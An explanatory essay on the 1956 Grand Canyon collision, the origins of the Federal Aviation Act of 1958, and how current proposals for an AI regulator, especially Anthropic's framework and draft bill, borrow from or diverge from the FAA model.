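# The 1956 Grand Canyon Collision, the FAA, and Proposals for an AI Agency

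## The collision and the state of air traffic control in 1956

On 30 June 1956 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon in Arizona. All 128 people aboard the two planes died, the worst airline accident up to that time. Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), now the Federal Aviation Administration. Supporters of AI regulation often name it as the agency to copy. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, with the most capable AI models undergoing technical testing as airplanes do.

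The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an online account of the accident, traces the agency's creation to the crash. American aviation already had several regulators in 1956, but they divided the work awkwardly.

### Who governed American flying

By 1956, the federal government had regulated aircraft for thirty years. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Department of Commerce licensed pilots, wrote air traffic rules and certified aircraft, which meant approving a design before the aircraft could carry passengers. It issued its first certificate for an aircraft type in March 1927.

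Air traffic control is a different job, and it came later. Controllers keep aircraft apart by giving pilots routes, altitudes and clearances, and they must do this for every flight, however sound the aircraft are. Airlines opened the first control centre for flights between cities, at Newark, in 1935. The Commerce Department took over that centre and two others the next year.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved these duties to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority, which President Roosevelt split in two in 1940. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which went back into the Commerce Department, issued certificates and ran civil air traffic control. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated the airlines' business, investigated accidents and wrote the safety rules under which the CAA ran the airways.

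Milner and Garonzik (1983), in *FAA's Silver Anniversary*, an issue of the agency's staff magazine, count this among the CAA's main weaknesses. Another was that the military had its own control system. The CAA could not settle airspace disputes with the armed forces itself and had to take them to interdepartmental committees. One of these committees had deadlocked over whether civil and military aircraft should share a civil or a military radio navigation system, and airlines were putting off buying equipment until they knew the answer.

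### How controllers kept aircraft apart

Radar covered only the areas around the big airports, so controllers could not see aircraft elsewhere. They relied instead on the radio reports crews made as they passed known checkpoints. Controllers wrote each aircraft's course, speed, altitude and expected time over the next checkpoint on slips of paper, and used these to estimate its position.

According to Milner and Garonzik, a controller using this method could not fix an aircraft's position to within five miles. To be safe, controllers kept aircraft at the same altitude at least ten minutes apart, which meant 30 to 100 miles. Faster aircraft needed more room, so the system could handle fewer of them.

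The CAA had little money for improvements. Its staff was the same size in 1955 as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. Its only long-range radars were a wartime set on loan from the military, with a range of less than 60 miles, and a set the military had discarded.

Controllers also separated aircraft only along the airways, which were corridors between radio beacons, and in certain other control areas. The rest was uncontrolled airspace. Airliners on long high-altitude flights could fly straight across it if the airline filed a plan with reporting points along the route. This saved distance and let crews use the best winds.

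A flight under instrument flight rules (IFR) followed a plan filed with air traffic control and could enter cloud. A flight under visual flight rules (VFR) stayed in clear air, and controllers might not know it was there, even on an airway. Because the two kinds of traffic mixed, a rule known as "see and be seen" made pilots in clear weather responsible for spotting and avoiding other aircraft themselves, whatever clearance they held.

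The CAB did not think highly of the rule, writing in its accident report that the concept existed "as a matter of necessity, with its known limitations". The rule had seemed tolerable because the sky was large and airliners were few. The FAA counts eighty mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955, none of them between two large transport aircraft. A separate CAB review of 32 collisions involving airline aircraft found only three in which both aircraft were on scheduled passenger flights.

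Closing the gap with a largely automatic control system would have cost $1 billion and taken about six years of development and installation, according to *The Shrinking Air*, a 1950s article in Time. Private pilots firmly opposed such a system, which was a big reason for the CAA's reluctance, according to the article.

### The two flights

TWA Flight 2, bound for Kansas City, was scheduled to leave Los Angeles at 8:30 but took off at 9:01 after a delay for minor maintenance. United Flight 718, bound for Chicago, followed at 9:04. TWA's route began farther north than United's, but their planned paths crossed near the Grand Canyon. Both were on IFR flight plans, TWA at 19,000 feet and United at 21,000. If both crews had kept to those altitudes, they would have crossed 2,000 feet apart.

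At 9:21 the TWA crew, nearing Daggett in the California desert, asked for 21,000 feet to avoid turbulence or, failing that, "1,000 on top". A TWA radio operator relayed the request to the Los Angeles control centre, and the controller there called a colleague in Salt Lake City, whose centre was responsible for the region ahead. The Los Angeles controller pointed out that United 718 was in the way at 21,000 feet. The Salt Lake controller agreed: "Yes, their courses cross and they are right together." The Los Angeles controller then refused the request for 21,000 feet.

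The TWA operator then reminded the controller of the second half of the request, "1,000 on top", which meant flying at any height at least 1,000 feet above the general cloud layer. The controller checked that the aircraft was already that far above the cloud and approved that half of the request.

The FAA now describes this as a VFR clearance, but the official Flight Information Manual of the time, which the CAB quoted, still classed such a flight as an IFR operation, with the pilot responsible for avoiding collisions. Controllers had refused to assign TWA 21,000 feet because they would then have had to separate it from United. The new clearance allowed the crew to fly at that altitude on its own responsibility, and TWA climbed to 21,000 feet.

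With the clearance, the Los Angeles controller sent the TWA crew an advisory that their traffic was United 718. The TWA operator added that United was at 21,000 feet, and the crew repeated the message back. Albright's (2014) review of the accident for other pilots, *Case Study TWA 2 & UAL 718*, points out that the United crew heard nothing about TWA.

Both aircraft then left the airways for uncontrolled airspace. At about 9:58 the United crew reported passing Needles, on the California border, at 21,000 feet, and expected to reach the Painted Desert at 10:31. A minute later the TWA crew reported the same altitude and expected to reach the Painted Desert at the same time. The Salt Lake controller had both messages by about 10:13, some eighteen minutes before the collision, and did not warn either crew.

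The matching times did not prove that the aircraft would be close together, because the Painted Desert was a long line of bearing running northwest from a radio station at Winslow, Arizona, and two aircraft could cross it in the same minute many miles apart. Still, the Salt Lake center had known since 9:21 that the courses crossed.

At 10:31, radio operators in Salt Lake City and San Francisco picked up a transmission they could not make out. Investigators later replayed the recording and identified it as the United crew saying "we're going in". In less than half a second of contact, the DC-7's left wing had struck the rear fuselage of the Constellation, whose tail came off.

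### What "see and be seen" asked of the pilots

The planned airspeeds give an idea of how fast the two aircraft came together. For speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂ on straight courses that meet at an angle *θ*, the closing speed is

√(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *θ*).

TWA had planned on 270 knots and United on 288, and the CAB put the angle at impact at about 25 degrees. Those figures give a closing speed of about 122 knots, or 140 miles an hour. Wind doesn't affect the result because it carried both aircraft alike. The estimate is rough because either crew may have been steering around clouds in the last minutes.

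That is slow compared with the 558 knots at which the same two aircraft would have closed head-on. The other aircraft's position and its lack of apparent movement were a greater difficulty for the pilots than the closing speed. On these figures, the Constellation would have been about 70 degrees to the left of the DC-7's nose, and the DC-7 almost directly off the Constellation's right side. Neither would have moved across the other's windows, because when two aircraft hold steady courses towards the same point, each stays at a fixed place in the other's view and only grows larger. A pilot scanning the sky therefore has no movement to notice, a problem that the CAB discussed in its report.

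The Board's investigators also calculated how long each United pilot could have had the Constellation in view, for several possible flight paths. From the captain's seat, it would have been visible for 50 to 120 seconds in a cloudless sky, but for as little as 12 seconds in the worst arrangement of clouds. At 122 knots, 120 seconds is about four nautical miles and 12 seconds is about 2,500 feet. In that time someone had to look in the right direction, recognise the danger and turn a four-engined airliner. The DC-7 was banked about 20 degrees to the right, relative to the Constellation, when they hit. Either a last-moment attempt to turn away or a turn around a cloud would explain the bank.

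### What the Board concluded

The Civil Aeronautics Board published its report in April 1957. It gave as the probable cause that neither crew saw the other aircraft soon enough to get out of its way, and it could not determine why. It listed possible reasons and wrote that any one of them, or several together, might have been at work:

- clouds between the aircraft
- the limited view from the cockpits, and the crews' normal duties there
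- distraction by other things, such as giving passengers a better view of the canyon
- the limits of human eyesight
- too little traffic information for flights en route, because air traffic control lacked facilities and staff

The Board's finding therefore includes the state of air traffic control as one of several possible explanations. Later accounts tend to treat it as more certain. Milner and Garonzik write that the CAB "pointed its finger" at inadequate facilities and staffing, but they omit that the Board had not chosen between its explanations. They also report that both pilots had told controllers before take-off of a plan to show passengers the canyon. The Board's list of findings does not mention sightseeing, and the statement of probable cause mentions it only as an example of what might have distracted a crew.

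Albright argues instead that the Board missed the real cause in its formal finding but identified it in the body of the report, where it observed that seeing other aircraft in flight is difficult. This criticism has some merit. When the only safeguard is that pilots see each other, nearly any collision can be attributed to their failure to do so. The finding is accurate, but it leaves open whether the crews fell short of a reasonable standard or the standard was one they could not meet. The 12-second case, which assumes the worst cloud conditions, suggests they could not meet it, but this is harder to judge if they had two clear minutes.

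The airlines, the crews and both aircraft had the proper certificates, and the Board's investigators found no sign that mechanical failure had played a part. Stricter testing of either aircraft design would not have prevented the collision.

Much of the public anger fell on a controller, whom both airlines and then the press blamed for not warning the crews. The charge was partly wrong, because the TWA crew had received and acknowledged a warning about United. The controller also had no duty to warn them. A CAA official testified that neither flight was legally under control when they collided, because both had left the airways. The blame was still understandable, since control staff had recognised the conflict at 9:21, refused TWA the altitude because of it, and then had both position reports for eighteen minutes.

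The CAA told the Board that it gave no traffic information outside controlled airspace because controllers were unaware of so many aircraft there that the information would be of little use. That is a fair reason for not promising a complete service, but a weaker one for saying nothing about two airliners that a controller did know about. The Board applied the existing rules and found that the Salt Lake controller had broken none, since he "was not required to issue traffic information" and had not volunteered any. Its report did not recommend changing the rules.

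## How far the collision caused the Federal Aviation Act of 1958

The dates suggest that the Grand Canyon collision contributed to the Federal Aviation Act but was not its only cause. The Eisenhower administration started the work that led to the FAA more than a year before the crash. Congress passed the Act two years after the crash, and about three months after a much smaller collision over Maryland. Popular accounts usually give the Grand Canyon collision more credit. Kennedy, writing for the History Channel's website, says the public outcry, press coverage and investigation led Congress to pass the Act, and Jalopnik's article is titled *The 70-Year-Old Plane Disaster That Led To The Creation Of The FAA*.

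### What was under way before the crash

In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired President Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, complained in a letter to his brother that nobody had properly studied the country's future air transport problems. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, a history that draws on the Eisenhower archives, begins its account of the FAA's origins with this letter. Rockefeller's committee brought in an investment banker, William Barclay Harding, to lead a group of seven consultants. At the end of 1955 they reported that the airspace was already overcrowded and that air traffic control was falling far behind the aircraft using it. They recommended a larger study led by someone of national reputation.

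More than four months before the collision, Eisenhower asked Edward Curtis, a retired general and a vice-president of Eastman Kodak, for a comprehensive plan for airports, navigation aids and traffic control, together with the laws, organisation and budgets needed to carry it out. In his *Letter to Edward P. Curtis on His Appointment as Special Assistant* (1956), dated 10 February, Eisenhower cited the growth of air travel and the coming of jets. He warned that delay would invite congestion and "needless hazard", but he mentioned no accident.

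Congress was looking at the problem too. That spring, the Senate held hearings under Mike Monroney of Oklahoma on charges that the Commerce Department had neglected the CAA (FAA, 2022). On 25 June, five days before the crash, a House subcommittee opened broader hearings on subjects including air traffic control, the effect of commercial jets and how the government organised its aviation work.

None of this was a decision to create an agency. Eisenhower had asked Curtis for recommendations on organisation but had not committed himself to any particular one.

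### From the collision to the Curtis report

The first visible change after the crash was in the CAA's budget. After several years of flat or falling budgets, its funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957. Over the next two years its total budget rose from about $278 million to $565 million. In November 1956 the agency ordered $9 million worth of long-range radars, its largest purchase of electronic equipment up to then.

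Some of the first increase would probably have come without the collision, because fiscal 1957 began on 1 July 1956, the day after it, and the CAA already had a five-year improvement programme. The later increases are easier to connect with public alarm.

Curtis sent Eisenhower an interim report on 4 April 1957, and the Cabinet approved it the next day. The Eno Center attributes the early report to the crash, arguing that the investigation had shown that better air traffic control would almost certainly have prevented it. This is doubtful, because the CAB published its findings only that same month, and they were far less definite. The Eno Center also mentions that Congress could still consider an April report in that year's session, which is a more ordinary reason for the timing. Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Interim Report of Edward P. Curtis* (1957) refers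 to "widespread attention" to the problem but does not name the accident.

The interim report dealt with the quarrel between the Commerce and Defense Departments over equipment. Curtis proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop, test and choose navigation and traffic control systems that both civil and military aircraft could use.

Curtis's final report, on 10 May, went much further. He warned of "a crisis in the making" and forecast that take-offs and landings would rise from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975. He wrote that, apart from radar around the main airports, the control system was much the same as the one built two decades earlier for the DC-3, which cruised at about 160 miles an hour. A separate engineering plan by Bassett, Alexander and colleagues (1957) covered the facilities the country would need over the next twenty years.

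Curtis recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency to run the new system and manage the functions that civil and military aviation shared. He also wanted controllers to separate all aircraft above a certain altitude in any weather. That rule would have covered both Grand Canyon flights if the altitude threshold had been low enough.

Congress moved quickly to create the temporary board, and Eisenhower signed the Airways Modernization Act on 14 August 1957. The act followed the draft Curtis had supplied almost word for word. The board consisted of the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and a chairman, Elwood Quesada, a retired general who had pioneered the use of radar to direct aircraft in the Second World War. Eisenhower had already chosen Quesada to put Curtis's plan into effect.

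The board did not control any traffic, and Congress set it to expire in June 1960. In the same Act, a non-binding "sense of Congress" provision called for a plan by 15 January 1959 for an independent aviation authority, in line with the Curtis report. Congress had therefore endorsed the agency in principle eight months before the first of the 1958 collisions. The airlines' trade association also came out in favour in November 1957.

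Collisions like the one over the Grand Canyon were still possible after the CAA designated all airspace above 24,000 feet as a control area in December 1957. The CAA could guarantee separation only between aircraft on instrument flight plans, and in clear weather military and private pilots could still fly in that airspace under visual rules.

### The two collisions of 1958

On 21 April 1958 an Air Force jet fighter hit a United DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing all 47 people on the airliner and both men in the fighter. The airliner was flying on an airway under an instrument flight plan. Civil controllers did not know about the fighter, and the Air Force controller directing it did not know about the airliner. The Grand Canyon flights had collided where nobody was separating traffic, whereas near Las Vegas two control systems were operating without contact with each other.

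On 20 May a military jet trainer collided with a Capital Airlines Viscount over Brunswick, Maryland, killing all eleven people on the Viscount and one of the two in the trainer. The next day Monroney introduced a bill to create a Federal Aviation Agency, and Representative Oren Harris introduced the same bill in the House. Within a day the Senate version had 33 cosponsors. The Senate hearings began on 22 May, according to the catalogue entry for *Federal Aviation Agency Act* (U.S. Senate, 1958).

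Quesada told the Cabinet on 6 June that the bill would serve the President's purposes with about six changes. He mainly wanted the agency to report to the President instead of Congress, and he wanted military officers to take part in its work. Eisenhower endorsed the legislation a week later in his *Special Message to the Congress* (1958). He wrote that he had planned to send Congress his own recommendations early in the next session, but that the Maryland collision had made the need "so urgent that the consolidation should be undertaken now".

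The Senate passed the bill on 14 July and the House on 4 August, both by voice vote. Eisenhower signed it on 23 August.

### How much credit the crash deserves

The argument that the Grand Canyon collision caused the Act rests mainly on the collision's effect on opinion. People were still citing it nearly two years later. Rothenberg's *The Crowded Sky*, published in the Harvard Crimson five days before the Maryland collision, opened with the Grand Canyon and Las Vegas collisions together. In his June message, Eisenhower wrote that the Grand Canyon crash had given "dramatic support" to the view that separating aircraft should not depend on chance or on pilots' eyesight, even in quiet airspace. In its account of the accident, the FAA calls it "a major factor" in the agency's creation, a more careful claim than the headlines make.

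But the crash cannot explain why Eisenhower appointed Curtis, or why the Act passed in the summer of 1958. The arrival of jets better explains the appointment. Boeing had flown its jet transport prototype in July 1954, and Time's *The Bird Watcher*, a profile of Quesada, describes Eisenhower wondering in the spring of 1955 whether the country was ready for jet airliners. The first scheduled American jet service began in October 1958, two months after Eisenhower signed the Act.

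The Maryland collision matters most in explaining the date of the Act. *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a divided Congress in which some members wanted to give the Airways Modernization Board time to work and others regarded it as a stopgap. After the Maryland collision, fewer members wanted to wait. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, a 2025 anniversary article, also attributes the urgency to the whole series of collisions.

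The collision that killed twelve people is unlikely to have created the agency on its own, though, since an earlier one that killed 128 had not. Monroney could introduce a bill overnight because Curtis had described the agency a year earlier and Congress had already asked for it. The administration had been aiming for January 1959, so the collisions brought its proposal forward by about seven months. In its chronology, the FAA concludes that the collisions "spurred governmental action already underway".

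The same description probably fits the Grand Canyon crash, although its effect is harder to measure. Eisenhower's letter had set Curtis no deadline, so there is no earlier timetable for comparison. The crash did not start the reform or lead directly to it, but it plausibly helped the CAA get its money and Curtis's proposals get through Congress in 1957.

It is unclear whether Congress would have acted without any collisions. *The Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, a legal comment published in the Michigan Law Review soon after the Act, acknowledges the earlier studies but argues that it took "several major air tragedies" to make Congress see the need for immediate action. This is a contemporary judgment rather than a test, but a reasonable one. If it is right, the collisions were necessary as a group, even though no single one was enough. Without the two in 1958, Congress would probably still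 have created some kind of agency by about 1960, when the temporary board was due to expire, but this is much less certain if the Grand Canyon crash hadn't happened either.

### Why earlier collisions had brought no agency

Mid-air collisions happened about once a month in the United States from 1950 through 1955. The FAA's chronology counts 65 in that period, and its account of the Grand Canyon accident counts 80. None involved two large airliners, so none killed nearly as many people as the Grand Canyon collision. The number of deaths must partly explain that collision's effect, but the Maryland collision shows that it was not the only reason.

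The CAA was also a poor advocate for reform. According to Time, it had nine administrators between 1940 and 1958, who served an average of 24 months, and none had enough White House support to overcome the Commerce Department's bureaucracy. The agency could expect little help from the Air Coordinating Committee, the interdepartmental body for civil and military disputes, which Quesada later described as a "conglomerate of conflicting interest".

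A new agency would also take powers away from Commerce, Defense and the CAB. On 3 June 1958 Eisenhower and Quesada met the Commerce Secretary and the Deputy Defense Secretary to make sure that both departments would give up jurisdiction. There had been no agreed plan to put to the departments after the collisions of the early 1950s, but by 1958 there was one, and Eisenhower was prepared to back it.

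### What the Act changed

In the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, Congress gave control of the airspace to one official, the FAA's Administrator. The Administrator could decide who used which airspace and write traffic rules for both civil and military aircraft. In a military emergency or in case of "urgent military necessity", the armed forces could still authorise their own aircraft to depart from the rules after notifying the Administrator.

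Congress also provided that the Administrator need not follow the decisions of any committee created by executive order. This provision looks like a direct response to the deadlocks of the Air Coordinating Committee, which Eisenhower abolished in 1960. By the end of that year the FAA had returned about 25,100 square miles of restricted or prohibited airspace to common use, and about 123,700 square miles of restricted blocks remained.

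Much of the rest of the Act transferred existing powers. The FAA took over the CAA's staff and work, and the functions of the Airways Modernization Board. The last head of the CAA became the FAA's deputy administrator. Safety rulemaking moved from the CAB because Eisenhower thought the body that controlled traffic and inspected aircraft should also write the rules. Aircraft certification also moved, but it was already three decades old, so neither the crash nor the Act created it. The Administrator had to set minimum standards for design and construction, could require tests, and issued a certificate if a design passed.

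Congress kept the CAB and ended its administrative ties to the Commerce Department. The CAB continued to regulate the airlines' business, and it could overturn some of the FAA's decisions on pilots' certificates. Curtis had wanted to move accident investigation from the CAB into the new agency, but Eisenhower argued that the public needed findings from a board with no responsibility for traffic control or airworthiness. Congress allowed the FAA to take part in investigations but left the finding of probable cause to the CAB alone.

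The FAA was "independent" only in that it stood outside any department. Its Administrator served no fixed term. By contrast, the five members of the CAB had six-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Administrator needed the Senate's consent and had to be a civilian when nominated. Quesada gave up his commission as a retired officer to qualify, and he left office on the day Eisenhower's presidency ended.

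Congress also told the Administrator to promote the industry he regulated. One section of the Act listed the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" among the aims he had to consider, and another directed him to foster air commerce at home and abroad. Congress cut back the promotional duty in 1996, when it made safety the agency's highest priority.

Existing agencies made the reform that most directly addressed the Grand Canyon collision. On 28 May 1958 the CAB allowed the CAA to designate routes between 17,000 and 35,000 feet on which every aircraft had to fly on instruments with the approval of air traffic control, even in clear weather. The CAB opened five of these routes on trial in June, more than two months before the Act. So air traffic control could replace "see and be seen" without a new agency, at least on a few routes. But the CAB acted only after almost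 two years and two more collisions. The FAA made the five routes permanent in 1959, and in October 1960 it began testing the same kind of control across 120,000 square miles around Chicago and Indianapolis.

### The New York collision of 1960

On 16 December 1960, a United DC-8 jet and a TWA Super Constellation collided over Brooklyn. All 128 people aboard the two planes died, the same number as in the Grand Canyon collision, which involved the same two airlines. The FAA counts eight deaths on the ground, although the usual total of 134 implies six.

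This collision happened between aircraft under air traffic control. The CAB found that the United crew had flown past their clearance limit and out of their assigned airspace. A change to the clearance had shortened their route by about 11 miles, and the Board concluded that they had not taken this into account. They were flying fast, and one of their two navigation receivers had failed, which added to their workload. The controllers did not know about the failure.

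From 17 February 1961, two months after the 1960 collision, the FAA required pilots on instrument flights to report such failures. It later ordered distance-measuring equipment for all turbine-powered aircraft and set a speed limit of 250 knots for most aircraft below 10,000 feet near their destination. The FAA could write these rules itself, whereas in 1956 the CAA would have had to ask the CAB for rules like these.

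## What proposals for an AI agency take from the FAA

People who want an AI regulator usually cite the FAA for how it checks aircraft. None of the prominent proposals appears to mention the Grand Canyon collision or how the agency came about. Amodei makes the fullest comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He groups AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that fall short. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda had argued earlier, in July 2025, for regulating AI like airlines.

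Amodei's company published a legislative proposal with the essay. The obligations it would place on developers follow his argument closely but don't mention the FAA. They refer to "a government agency", which could be an existing one.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. At a quadrillion operations per second each, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

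The financial condition exempts small companies, so one could release a dangerous model without coming under the rules, whereas a new airliner needs a certificate no matter who builds it. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on what models can do.

The rules cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and AI that automates research in ways that make the other three risks worse. Developers would have to test their models for each risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models and judges its safety claims. The evaluator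 would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

Anthropic is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, and offers lawmakers several options. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's findings showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for each of these remedies. Congress could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

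This is looser than aircraft certification. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA approves its design, so the manufacturer has to wait if there are doubts. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without prior approval, and the agency would need grounds to stop it. That is closer to the FAA's power to ground aircraft already in service.

There is a case against starting with fixed requirements or an approval system. Amodei argues that a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important risks. He also writes that a fixed list of requirements in voluntary policies like Anthropic's own can lead to 95% of compliance work going into things that hardly matter. An approval system needs a standard for the regulator to apply, and AI researchers don't yet agree on one.

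They also lack the organisations to apply it. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work, including the bodies that would assess models, does not exist yet. Anthropic admits its own framework has the same problem.

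### The draft bill and the November essay

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a model. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department could do so only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

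Anthropic had dropped or weakened several of the framework's protections. In June it had suggested licensing evaluators, rating them, assigning them at random and paying them from a common fund. In the draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but certify themselves, and the company under review could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on their findings. An evaluator that discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

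Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would also require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, sets no standards for evaluators and would never let Commerce set any. He also points out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode adds that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

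*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft bill left out some of what the company wanted and that parts of it needed improving. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and compared that role to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. This departs from the FAA model, in which the agency can ground an aircraft by its own order and the manufacturer can challenge the order afterwards. Mowshowitz wants the same sequence for AI because some mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo.

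Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, but it is at least as good a reason for quick judicial review of a blocking order as for requiring the government to win in court first.

The next month, Amodei (2026) outlined a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He kept risk assessments and outside testing, and added evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. He also proposed giving the government power to block risky training, and requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both go beyond what the FAA does for aircraft designs, since it decides whether an airliner is fit to fly but doesn't set the pace at which Boeing develops a successor.

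Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might come to look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". The law's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, however, Stanton (2026) expects a cool response from the White House.

### Designs based on other agencies, or on none

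Proposals for an AI agency predate Anthropic's use of the FAA as an example. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license the development of models above a certain capability level and could revoke those licences. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as an international precedent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus preferred a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead.

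A drug regulator is in some ways a closer match for an AI agency than the FAA is. Its staff often have to rely on trials to judge a product whose workings nobody fully understands, whereas engineers can usually explain why a wing will hold.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed an AI Regulatory Commission. Members of such commissions have traditionally had the same protection from dismissal as members of the CAB. Congress's power to guarantee that protection is now in doubt, because in several orders in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove commissioners without the cause that the law required. The FAA of 1958 provides no model for such protection, because the President could dismiss its Administrator at will.

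The most far-reaching proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a much smaller plan that would create a programme inside the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Hawley called it "pretty modest" (Raw Story, 2026, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

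Others doubt that the country needs a new agency whose main task is to regulate AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in 2024 that using existing legal powers was the most effective approach, at least in the near term. Their worked example was commercial aviation. On this view, the FAA should regulate AI in cockpits and control towers because it already knows what can go wrong there, and other agencies should do the same in their own fields.

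This works well for an AI product with one use, but less well for a general-purpose model that can write software, advise a biologist and help to train its successor. No existing agency was set up to deal with a developer losing control of a model, for example. CSET's argument and Anthropic's framework conflict less than they seem to, because CSET's mostly concerns uses of AI and Anthropic's concerns the underlying models.

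The Trump administration has so far chosen a voluntary system. In a June 2026 executive order, the President ruled out mandatory licensing and asked companies to submit advanced models to the government 30 days before release, according to *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei welcomed the order but wanted testing to be compulsory.

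Two weeks after signing the order, the administration moved against Anthropic on security grounds, and Senator Brian Schatz accused it of "picking winners and losers". Citing the government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5, Mowshowitz argues that it can already take a model down in practice but has no settled procedure for doing so. If he is right, a law would mainly define and limit a power the government already has.

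### Certification was not the reform of 1958

The proposals that cite the FAA mostly borrow from aircraft certification, which was already three decades old when Congress created the FAA in 1958. The reform that year put one official in charge of the airspace. The table compares the main functions.

| What the FAA does | Nearest equivalent in the AI proposals |
|---|---|
| Approves aircraft designs before use | Testing of frontier models, usually without approval before release |
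| Grounds unsafe aircraft | Power to block a model or restrict one already released |
| Licenses pilots | Altman's proposed licence for developers is the closest |
| Separates aircraft in flight | No direct equivalent; Amodei's limits on pace come closest |
| Sets traffic rules for civil and military aircraft | None |

Certification and traffic control deal with different dangers. Inspectors certify one aircraft design at a time. Testing either aircraft in the 1956 collision would not have revealed the danger, because both were sound and nobody was keeping them apart.

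AI may also have dangers of this second kind. Amodei writes that commercial competition can drive companies into "a race to the bottom" on safety, which no test of a single model would detect. His proposal to regulate the pace of development is the closest these plans come to air traffic control, because it is partly meant to manage how companies affect one another. The resemblance is loose because controllers know how far apart two aircraft must be, while nobody has a comparable measure for AI companies.

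A few provisions put scattered powers in one place. In Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Federal law would also replace some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. These provisions slightly resemble the unification of 1958, but their purpose is nearly the opposite. Congress gave the FAA's Administrator authority to decide who used the airspace, whereas Anthropic's draft would give Commerce a narrow right to ask a judge to block a model and would prevent others from acting. Cimino says the government's national security powers and export controls would remain, so Commerce's authority would still be incomplete.

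Putting the AI agency in the Commerce Department is also an odd choice for a plan that began with the FAA, because Congress created the FAA partly by taking civil air traffic control away from Commerce.

The Sanders–Casar department would be closer in form, because it would give AI its own Cabinet-level regulator. A true counterpart to the 1958 Act would also cover the armed forces, the government's most powerful user of AI, as the FAA's traffic rules did except in emergencies. The obligations Anthropic proposes apply to developers and would give the agency no authority over how the military uses their models.

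Supporters of the comparison could answer that AI doesn't need this kind of unification. Civil and military aircraft had to share the same airspace, while two models can run in separate data centres without interfering with each other. That is fair, but it also means that the reform that followed the collisions of the 1950s offers little support for an AI agency, so the case for one has to rest on the record of aircraft certification.

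### Regulatory capture and Anthropic's interests

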